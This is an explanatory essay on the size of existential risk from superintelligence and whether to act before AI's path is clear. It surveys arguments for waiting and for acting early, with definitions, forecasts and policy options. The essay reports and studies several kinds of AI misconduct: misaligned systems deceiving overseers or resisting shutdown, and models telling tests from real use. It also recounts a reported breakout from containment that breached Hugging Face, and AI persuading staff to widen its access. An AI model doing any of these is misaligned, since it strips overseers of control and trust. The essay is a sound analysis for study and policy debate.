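# How large the existential risk from superintelligence is, and whether to act before its path is clear

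## The two questions and the terms they use

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies say it is their goal. Some people who study advanced AI think it could kill everyone, or take the future permanently out of human hands. Others find this far-fetched. They disagree on two questions: how large the risk is, and whether to act on it now, while nobody can see how the technology will develop, or later, when its path is clearer.

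Answering the first question does not settle the second. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% can still disagree about whether to act now. One would wait because she expects AI to fail in small, visible ways well before it can fail in large ones, and thinks that rules written today would fit the wrong technology and be hard to repeal. The other would act at once because he expects the small failures to come late or to look like ordinary bugs, and thinks that by the time the danger is plain nobody will be able to stop. Their dispute is over how much anyone will learn by waiting and what will still be possible afterwards.

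People who give similar estimates of the risk can still respond to it differently. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, have given overlapping estimates, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Amodei's company builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world, while Hinton has signed a call to end efforts to build superintelligence, according to Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*. Someone who thinks the risk is low may also favor action. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds scenarios in which people lose control of AI only weakly plausible, but still concludes that regulators should keep monitoring for them.

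Definitions of superintelligence often differ by only a word or two, but those words can change by years when an AI system would qualify. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the call that Hinton signed, sets the bar at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the press release from the institute, a campaigning nonprofit, used "most". AI systems are much stronger at some tasks than at others, so one could meet the "most" definition long before the other two. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. It means AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work, though its definition also varies between surveys.

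### What counts as a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives the most-cited definition of an existential risk: one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe, which Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord distinguishes three outcomes that could be locked in: a world without people, a world without civilisation, and a world whose civilisation survives in a terrible form. An outcome is locked in when it is impossible or extremely difficult to change. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) treats Bostrom's and Ord's definitions as essentially equivalent.

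Both definitions cover more than extinction. Greaves explains that extinction alone would leave out a nuclear war whose survivors never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses new technology to control the whole world permanently. It would also include too much, because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Only early extinction can count. Bostrom also lists "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never comes near the limits of what technology can do, as an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on superintelligence, meant to prevent an existential catastrophe, might therefore count as one under his definition.

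"Permanent" is the difficult word here. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow. A good future remains possible, so strictly speaking the potential is still there, yet hardly anyone would want to leave this case out. Her remedy is to work with expected value: how good the possible futures are, averaged by their probability. Write V for the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, V(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and V(X) for the value if humanity goes painlessly extinct at once. Leaving aside a technical choice about how to revise the probabilities, C is an existential catastrophe when

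V − V(C) > α × (V − V(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and would accept 50%. The event, in other words, costs nearly as much as extinction would. She also describes a dictatorship whose inner circle alone knows that no revolt can succeed, so that everyone else lives on in hope after the catastrophe has already happened. Anyone who plans to wait for proof should bear that case in mind.

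Much of the concern about AI, short of extinction, is about permanent disempowerment. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this means that people lose their influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to regain it, though they may remain numerous and prosperous. People who hand a task to a machine are not disempowered as long as they can still challenge and revise the arrangement. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but grants that this can be questioned. The word also has weaker senses. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three and, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that many kinds of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

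Forecasters often count deaths because they need outcomes they can check. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, forecasters with strong track records and the general public, defines a global catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive, which would now be over 800 million people. This category only partly overlaps with existential catastrophe. A plague that killed a fifth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors recovered. The definition also excludes a permanent AI takeover that killed no one, even though that would be existential. A survey reported by the University of Queensland (2026) set a much lower threshold, defining "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy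 and civil rights.

A probability therefore means very little without a stated outcome, time horizon and condition. In a Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 if progress is slow, and at 10% by 2100 if it is rapid. A condition such as "if AGI is built" also affects the figure. Someone who says 20% on that condition, and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving this century, has an overall figure for the century of about 10%, ignoring catastrophes from less advanced AI. People leave most of these details out when they compare their p(doom), the informal name for a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios notes that some people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

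### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control is the most discussed route to catastrophe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, describes it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. This requires three things. The systems must be able to hide what they are doing, carry out long plans and survive attempts to shut them down. They must tend to use those abilities against people's wishes. And someone must deploy them where they have, or can get, enough access to do harm. The tendency could come from a person's instructions, but the more common worry is misalignment, meaning that a system comes out of training with goals its developers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in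 the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place. A far more capable system with a wrong goal might deceive its overseers or resist shutdown so that it could keep pursuing that goal. The report distinguishes this from a "passive" version, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system seizing it.

Human misuse requires no such failure, because the system is doing what a user who wants mass death asks of it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would lower the barriers for rogue actors. *ASI existential risk*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025), gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Its attacks killed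 dozens, though by one historian's account the police found enough sarin in its possession to kill over four million people. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would greatly increase the supply of "apocalyptic competence". Developers can train systems to refuse requests for help with mass killing, but others can remove that training. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an existing open model far more helpful with pandemic agents. How bad this could get depends on whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity, though nobody knows of one today.

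Nielsen argues that both routes stem from the power that superintelligence would give whoever, or whatever, wields it. If he is right, doubting that AI will go rogue is not enough to dismiss the risk, and solving misalignment would not remove it. This argument is hard to fault. He also argues that alignment research may bring the danger closer, since well-behaved systems sell better and draw more money into the race. This second claim is weaker, because it depends on how fast companies would have gone without that research, which is very hard to know.

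### Waiting, delay and the range of actions

Waiting means postponing intervention in AI development until people know more, while delay means postponing superintelligence itself. A government that waits doesn't slow development, and one that delays superintelligence has already intervened, so a government can't do both at once. It can do neither, for instance by requiring companies to start reporting accidents now without making them slow down, so someone who opposes a halt today doesn't necessarily favour waiting. A government can also wait at first and then stop development if a warning event occurs, meaning a visible failure or harm, short of catastrophe, that shows the danger is real.

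The mildest actions are forms of preparation, which let development continue. One is safety research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists topics such as evaluating systems, assessing the risk of losing control of them, and verifying that they work as specified. Another is monitoring, in which governments or outside evaluators track the abilities that would make a catastrophe possible. Reporting duties require more of companies, which know things about their own systems that nobody else does. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, for example, have committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. Against cyberattacks, it might mean keeping backups offline and dividing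 networks into segments so that an intruder cannot reach everything. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence so far on how well such measures work against harms from AI.

Restriction, meaning binding limits on building or releasing AI systems, is more burdensome. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on June 12, 2026, the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two models Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A limit imposed after release comes too late for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because no one can recall the copies. The most drastic restriction is a halt. The Future of Life Institute's statement, with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition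 would not apply to other AI and has no set end date.

A cheap measure such as monitoring wastes some money if it proves unnecessary, while an unnecessary halt to AI development could delay cures and economic growth for years. Someone can therefore consistently support monitoring now and waiting on everything else.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Evidence is also limited because developers keep much of what they know to themselves and pre-release tests are poor predictors of real-world behaviour. Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a reassuring result may be less reliable than it seems. The assessment makes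 no policy recommendations. It concludes that the trajectory of AI (how fast it develops, in what technical form, who builds it and under what rules) remains "deeply uncertain". Governments seldom have conclusive evidence about anything, so the practical dispute is over how much evidence each kind of action needs.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

Parts of that assessment are already out of date. Working from evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs of about half an hour. They judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. A year later, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Often" is a weaker standard than "reliably", but the change is still large. AI has also helped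 to solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In February, Bengio and colleagues could cite only rudimentary evasion of controls in laboratory settings. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio and colleagues also note that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than those they release. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey took Anthropic's voluntary withholding of its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had already arrived.

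## The case for waiting until the path is visible

Someone can accept all of this about where AI stands and still think it is too early to act against superintelligence. There are several separate arguments for that view, and only some of them depend on superintelligence being far away.

### Nobody can make an undesigned machine safe

Engineers learn to make machines safe largely by studying how they fail. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared regulating the most advanced AI models to regulating jet airlines in 1925. Nobody had built a jet by then, so a regulator could not have written a useful rule about turbine blades or cabin pressure. LeCun made the comparison in a Financial Times interview, which PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates to October 19, 2023. Today in the Markets quotes him as calling the debate on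 existential risk "very premature" until someone has a design for a system that can learn as well as a cat.

Others extend the point from engineering to law. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that nobody can design institutions to govern a superintelligence before one exists. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that an effective ban would have to stop nearly all advanced AI research, because no test separates a superintelligence from an ordinary advanced system, or research that leads to one from research that doesn't. This is a good argument against a law that relies on the word "superintelligence", because its definitions vary so much. It has less force against rules about things that already exist, such as a duty to report when a system escapes its test environment. Kaplan himself wants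 independent experts to test and approve the more powerful systems.

LeCun's argument depends on human-level AI coming from a design quite unlike today's, so that people can learn little from today's systems about how to make it safe. He still expected a new design on October 12, 2026, when he said in Seoul that AI needs an entirely new kind of system to understand the physical world, according to the Korean news report *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"* (Park, 2026). He also opposed calls to slow development, arguing that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear. Earlier that month, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was not at all worried about that danger.

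But his comparison with jets has changed. In Seoul he said that, given proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. People who can already write such standards are not in the position of a regulator in 1925. The cat is also an odd standard, because what a system can do matters more for safety than how efficiently it learned to do it. The systems that have helped solve famous problems in mathematics may well still learn less efficiently than a cat.

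### Later work is better aimed and cheaper

Andrew Ng, who helped start the Google Brain research group and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave this argument its best-known form in February 2015. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Colonists might one day suffer terribly from overpopulation there, but nobody can do anything useful about it yet. Ng allowed that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years. He claimed only that working on the problem now would not be productive, and someone who thinks the eventual danger is very serious could agree with him.

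Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made a fuller case for waiting. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that people will know more later and that whatever money they save will have grown. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 being given the job of preventing nuclear war or social media addiction. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a June 2022 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he added that people have usually controlled past systems by knowing in detail how those systems do their work. He also expects most failures to be easy to spot. For example, a taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would soon notice and replace it.

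At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million saved for ten years becomes about $1.6 million. Saved for a century, it becomes about $130 million, which would pay for a far larger effort against a far better understood problem. So the argument for saving is very strong if the technology is a century away and quite weak if it is a decade away. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

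Hanson made an exception for the case where a single breakthrough produces powerful AI all at once and nobody can influence it afterwards. If such a breakthrough were equally likely in any year and the average wait were 200 years, the chance of it next year would be 0.5%, which Hanson agreed would be high enough to justify working on the problem now. If progress consists of many small steps instead, people can predict the date much better and see it coming. He thinks small steps are far more likely because innovation has usually worked that way. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800.

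People can use smooth progress to judge when to start only if they know how far away superintelligence is, and Hanson's estimate now looks much too long. He also said that people should build up a research field only just before they need it, which means waiting if superintelligence is a century away but starting now if it is fifteen years away. It is unclear whether Hanson would still say it is too early to start.

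Ng has kept his conclusion but changed his reason for it. In 2015 he cited machine translation, where systems had read far more text than any person could and still translated far worse than people did. Translation systems have improved enormously since then, though they still need much more text than a person does. In December 2023, in the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he said he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. This is no longer an argument about timing, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to prepare for it later either.

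### Early limits and the people they burden

An early limit on AI falls on the people who build and use it, nearly all of whom have done no harm. Ng told the Senate forum that government should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He compared AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can run machinery in a bioweapons lab, so he said it makes sense to regulate weapons and medical devices, not motors by size. He also said that large companies exaggerate the danger to get rules, such as licensing, that would keep out new competitors.

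This argument is stronger than Hanson's because it doesn't depend on how far away superintelligence is. But it doesn't justify waiting until someone gets hurt. Ng wants medical devices to be safe before they reach patients. He requires a specific use with harms that people can describe, and he assumes that a model does nothing dangerous until somebody builds it into a product. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 was still in testing. Kaplan is not alarmed by the incident, because OpenAI had disabled the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks, the model finished the task and reported its results, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion. He may well be right about why the model did it, but it still broke into another company's systems during testing, and rules that applied only to finished products would not have covered that.

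Another argument for waiting is that legislators have limited time. Ng told the forum that talk of extinction might distract them from AI products that are actually risky, and that it was putting students off careers in AI. El Louadi makes the stronger charge that fear of superintelligence lets the dominant companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust and privacy rules. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI hype, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI is already doing harm and that the focus on doom has made matters worse.

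None of them shows that concern about extinction crowds out the rest. The European Union's AI Act lists loss of control in the same paragraph as cyberattacks and disinformation, as Constantin points out. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* estimates that papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Concern for present harms can also be a reason to act early. The computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe in superintelligence, but he argues in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026) that AI companies run reckless experiments in pursuit of it, and he supports intervention for that reason.

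### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest statement of the case against drastic action. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet did, with its large economic and social effects also arriving over decades.

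Their reasoning begins with how a technology spreads. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn the method into products, and people and firms decide whether to adopt them. Then the technology diffuses, as organisations, habits and laws change to make use of it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects. After Thomas Edison's first central power station, it took nearly 40 years for electricity to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads.

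Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis. Ordinary use is also limited. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

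Narayanan and Kapoor also reject sudden takeoff, in which AI starts to improve itself and leaves people behind within a short time. They think AI will do a gradually growing share of AI research. Even if methods improved without limit, they argue, the results would still have to pass through products and adoption. They accept that AI's abilities may go on rising indefinitely, but they think people can stop a capable system from acquiring dangerous power. Operators can audit it, monitor it, give it only the access it needs for its task, and install circuit breakers that halt it when something goes wrong. A system that took its instructions too literally would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. (Whether failures would reliably show up in that order is a separate question.)

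"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The paper contrasts this with the risk of nuclear war, which depends on how events unfold and which more observation probably won't resolve. If misalignment is like the asteroid, waiting is valuable because it gives researchers time to find out whether the risk is real. The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is one of degree, since unknown facts, such as whether a leader plans an invasion, could settle the question of war too. It adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed the threat of COVID-19 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. The asteroid comparison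 has another weakness, which is that the astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and could expect their measurements to come first, while nobody can count on research settling the question of misalignment before a catastrophe.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to act, and to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Governments would fund research on how criminals and other attackers actually use AI, monitor its use and failures, and tell researchers what evidence would help policymakers most. Because Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, they favour policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI proves right.

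Their main recommendation is resilience, including early warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and stronger defences against cyberattacks. People who fear superintelligence can support all of these preparations. Other parts of their programme are harder to support. They would promote open models and competition among developers, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend doing so cautiously and being ready to change course.

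What they oppose is nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many people or organisations can get powerful AI. In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), they answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary action by government. They use three marks to judge how extraordinary an intervention is:

- It restricts activity because of harms that people anticipate but that nobody has demonstrated.
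- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product someone else might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Having one of the three marks doesn't rule an intervention out, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. The test is useful because it separates measures people often lump together. Pre-release testing by voluntary agreement scores low. Export controls on chips also score low, in their view, since countries often restrict sensitive exports. The US government's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 scores higher because it affected a company and many customers who had harmed nobody.

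Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that nonproliferation is brittle. Keeping nuclear weapons scarce has taken inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and it has been feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck in AI, because the main techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license models, restrict open releases and perhaps control what researchers publish. American controls on encryption imposed some similar restrictions before the courts and the government rolled them back. Even with such restrictions on AI, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the effort, leaving society exposed if it had neglected its other defences.

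Kapoor and Narayanan offer computer security as a model for resilience. Automated tools have long been able to find software flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download these tools. Defenders made better use of them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. For biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that there will be some harm along the way. Attackers had the advantage for a while in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Resilience also requires many agencies to legislate, spend and coordinate, and they admit that the US government is bad at this.

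Their argument is convincing against any plan to keep an existing ability out of other people's hands for long, but much less so against a halt. Developers who are months behind the most capable models can catch up only with systems that exist, and nobody can leak or copy a more dangerous system if nobody trains one. Rival governments would have to agree to a halt and check on one another, and cheaper training would make cheating easier. These are reasons to doubt that governments could bring a halt about, but someone who thought they could would be able to support both a halt and resilience.

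### How fast AI spreads, and whether distance matters

The AI Futures Project, which expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest ones set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to adopt a sepsis tool, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from ChatGPT needs only a phone. The group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert users, face little regulation, and can put a new model to work on AI research at once.

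Narayanan and Kapoor have a fair answer about the doctors and lawyers. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still makes the decision, and many people in a profession can use AI while spending few hours on it. They could add that a research tool inside an AI company has no power over the outside world until someone gives it some. That answer is less secure since the Hugging Face breach, which didn't require anyone at Hugging Face to adopt the model. They have no answer about armed forces, because they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis.

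They also concede in their 2026 essay that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow diffusion therefore supports their claims about jobs and growth, where Thompson agrees with them, much better than their claims about safety, which depend on defenders keeping up with attackers. The modest economic effects so far are also weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's scenario, which begins inside the AI companies and doesn't need the rest of the economy to change first.

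The group's other main reply is that preparing early can be worthwhile even if a crisis is distant. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for what might follow the world they describe, but they compare looking beyond it to predicting electricity at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project guesses from this that they have 50 to 100 years in mind. It says people today wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses, borrowed less and prescribed fewer antibiotics. Preparing early is less valuable when a danger is remote and hard to foresee, but it still has some value.

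Those examples support the group's case less than it supposes. People knew how debt accumulates and how a housing shortage affects prices long before either became a crisis, but they lacked the will to act. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Hanson, can reply that superintelligence is more like nuclear war as seen from the year 1000, when nobody could have said what to prepare for. That reply is weaker because Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend a good deal of early preparation. The AI Futures Project calls them "maybe 75% allies" and shares their support for transparency, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. The two sides still disagree mostly about what to do when a measure against superintelligence would make other risks worse, or when a measure against other risks would make the risk from superintelligence worse.

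### The persuasion forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argued that chance determines much of the outcome in both areas, and that people already perform about as well as possible. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the limit to be at the human level, arguing that someone who had only met the people of one village would not have predicted that anyone could be as persuasive as Ronald Reagan.

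*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, published in June 2026 by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI competed against trained humans, as the forecast required. It is less clear whether donating goes against the giver's self-interest. When Narayanan and Kapoor discussed an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, they objected that people often give to charity of their own accord. Losing an argument does even less harm to a person's interests. Read strictly, the forecast therefore survives, because persuading someone to donate is very different from persuading them to do something ruinous or dangerous.

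The reasoning behind the forecast has held up less well. A system raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers, so the canvassers were not close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve. The limit may be lower when people are asked to give up more, but anyone who claims this now needs to show it.

Narayanan and Kapoor might also say that AI should be compared with people who use AI, since they doubt that it can be meaningfully more capable than people working with its help. A canvasser with a chatbot might well be as persuasive as the chatbot alone. But for keeping AI under control, the person who matters is the one being persuaded, such as an employee whom a system is trying to talk into giving it wider access. Another AI could advise her, but only if she realised she needed advice.

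Most of their case, including the evidence on slow diffusion, the three marks of extraordinary intervention and the objections to nonproliferation, would stand even if this forecast were wrong and AI became more persuasive than any human. But their confidence that people can keep very capable systems under control depends partly on the forecast. They wrote that control would be much easier "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern", and that concern now looks reasonable. Audits and monitoring work only if the people who run them can resist persuasion by the AI. Anyone who takes their advice on resilience should therefore add protections for those people, such as requiring several of them to agree before a system gets more access.

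## The case for acting before the path is set

Narayanan and Kapoor would have governments do a good deal before anyone knows where AI is heading, such as improving cyber defences and collecting reports of incidents. Other people want governments and companies to go much further, and to start now, even though they can't see the path either. Most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Nobody can undo an existential catastrophe, so nobody can learn from the first one and do better next time. This is true by definition, though whether AI could cause one is an empirical question.
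2. The measures that might prevent it take years to put in place. This is an empirical claim about laws, treaties and institutions.
3. AI development may speed up sharply, above all once AI systems do most of the research. This is an empirical claim too, and it is a forecast.
4. The last moment at which action would still work may therefore come before the danger is plain. This follows only if clear warning comes late, which is another empirical claim.

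The claim that institutions are slow has the best support. The American and Soviet governments negotiated on and off for nine years before they signed the START arms treaty in 1991, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt AI development. Suppose a measure takes L years to put in place, and the danger becomes plain W years before it is too late. Waiting for plain evidence works only if W ≥ L. If L is nine and W is five, the measure arrives four years too late. If AI made its own development ten times as fast, those five years of warning would shrink to six months, while treaty talks might take about as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that institutions are slow and still reject the case for acting early, because they expect AI's effects to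 arrive over decades, which would make W long.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably speed up technological progress. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period when AI takes over research and progress becomes extremely fast. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Together, these amount to growth of more than tenfold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. So once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort should start to grow at roughly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years.

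To show how that would affect decisions, they imagine the last hundred years compressed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course.

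More research effort doesn't guarantee proportionally more results, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains wherever people have to wait for experiments, as in drug development. They also accept that progress in AI could stall. The forecast is therefore much less certain than the claim about institutions, but the argument requires only a serious chance that the forecast is right. The argument doesn't establish which measures to take early, and its supporters disagree widely about that.

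### Prepare now

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly favor preparing early, and compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above 50% and think one could easily start in the next ten years, but their advice doesn't depend on odds that high. Much of the preparation would waste little if it proved needless, and would be enormously valuable otherwise.

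Some of their examples would indeed take little effort. Civil servants in the United States and Britain who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the most capable AI models, so governments could change their procurement and security rules before they urgently need good advice. Developers could decide now what an AI should do if a president orders it to act in a way that might violate the constitution. Governments could also agree on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers, because otherwise each advance might look too small to justify a response. Researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies that cross certain lines, but they would have to do this soon, since they will lose most of their bargaining power once AI can do their jobs.

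Other proposals have bigger downsides. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour mandatory testing before release, partly because it would slow development when it is moving fastest. They would also spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no small group can seize control. Their strangest suggestion is to speed up some AI research now, so that developers have fewer easy improvements left to find when AI starts improving itself and progress accelerates less abruptly. If they are wrong about that, speeding up research could do serious harm, so the comparison with insurance doesn't fit all their proposals.

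Some people who expect superintelligence give a different reason for waiting. They argue that if its builders fail to make it safe, nothing else will matter, and if they succeed, it can solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better, and limited value in preparing for nanotechnology yet. But a politician or a company's leaders could use a less advanced AI to seize power, and would then control the superintelligence too. Some opportunities also close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and may reach major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space treaty has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

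Rivals have an opportunity to agree to share power only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country with a 20% chance of ending up in control of everything should prefer a guaranteed 20% share, presumably because the first fifth of such vast resources is worth far more to it than the last. Its rival can reason in the same way, so both gain by agreeing to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has this reason to share. This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the agreement might not hold, since the winner would gain by breaking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard.

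Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, argues for early action as a precaution. Nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, he writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, and the possible harm includes extinction. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about, and thinks they are far from having the very strong evidence they would need. Laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Before ChatGPT, most AI researchers, including Bengio, thought abilities like ChatGPT's were decades away.

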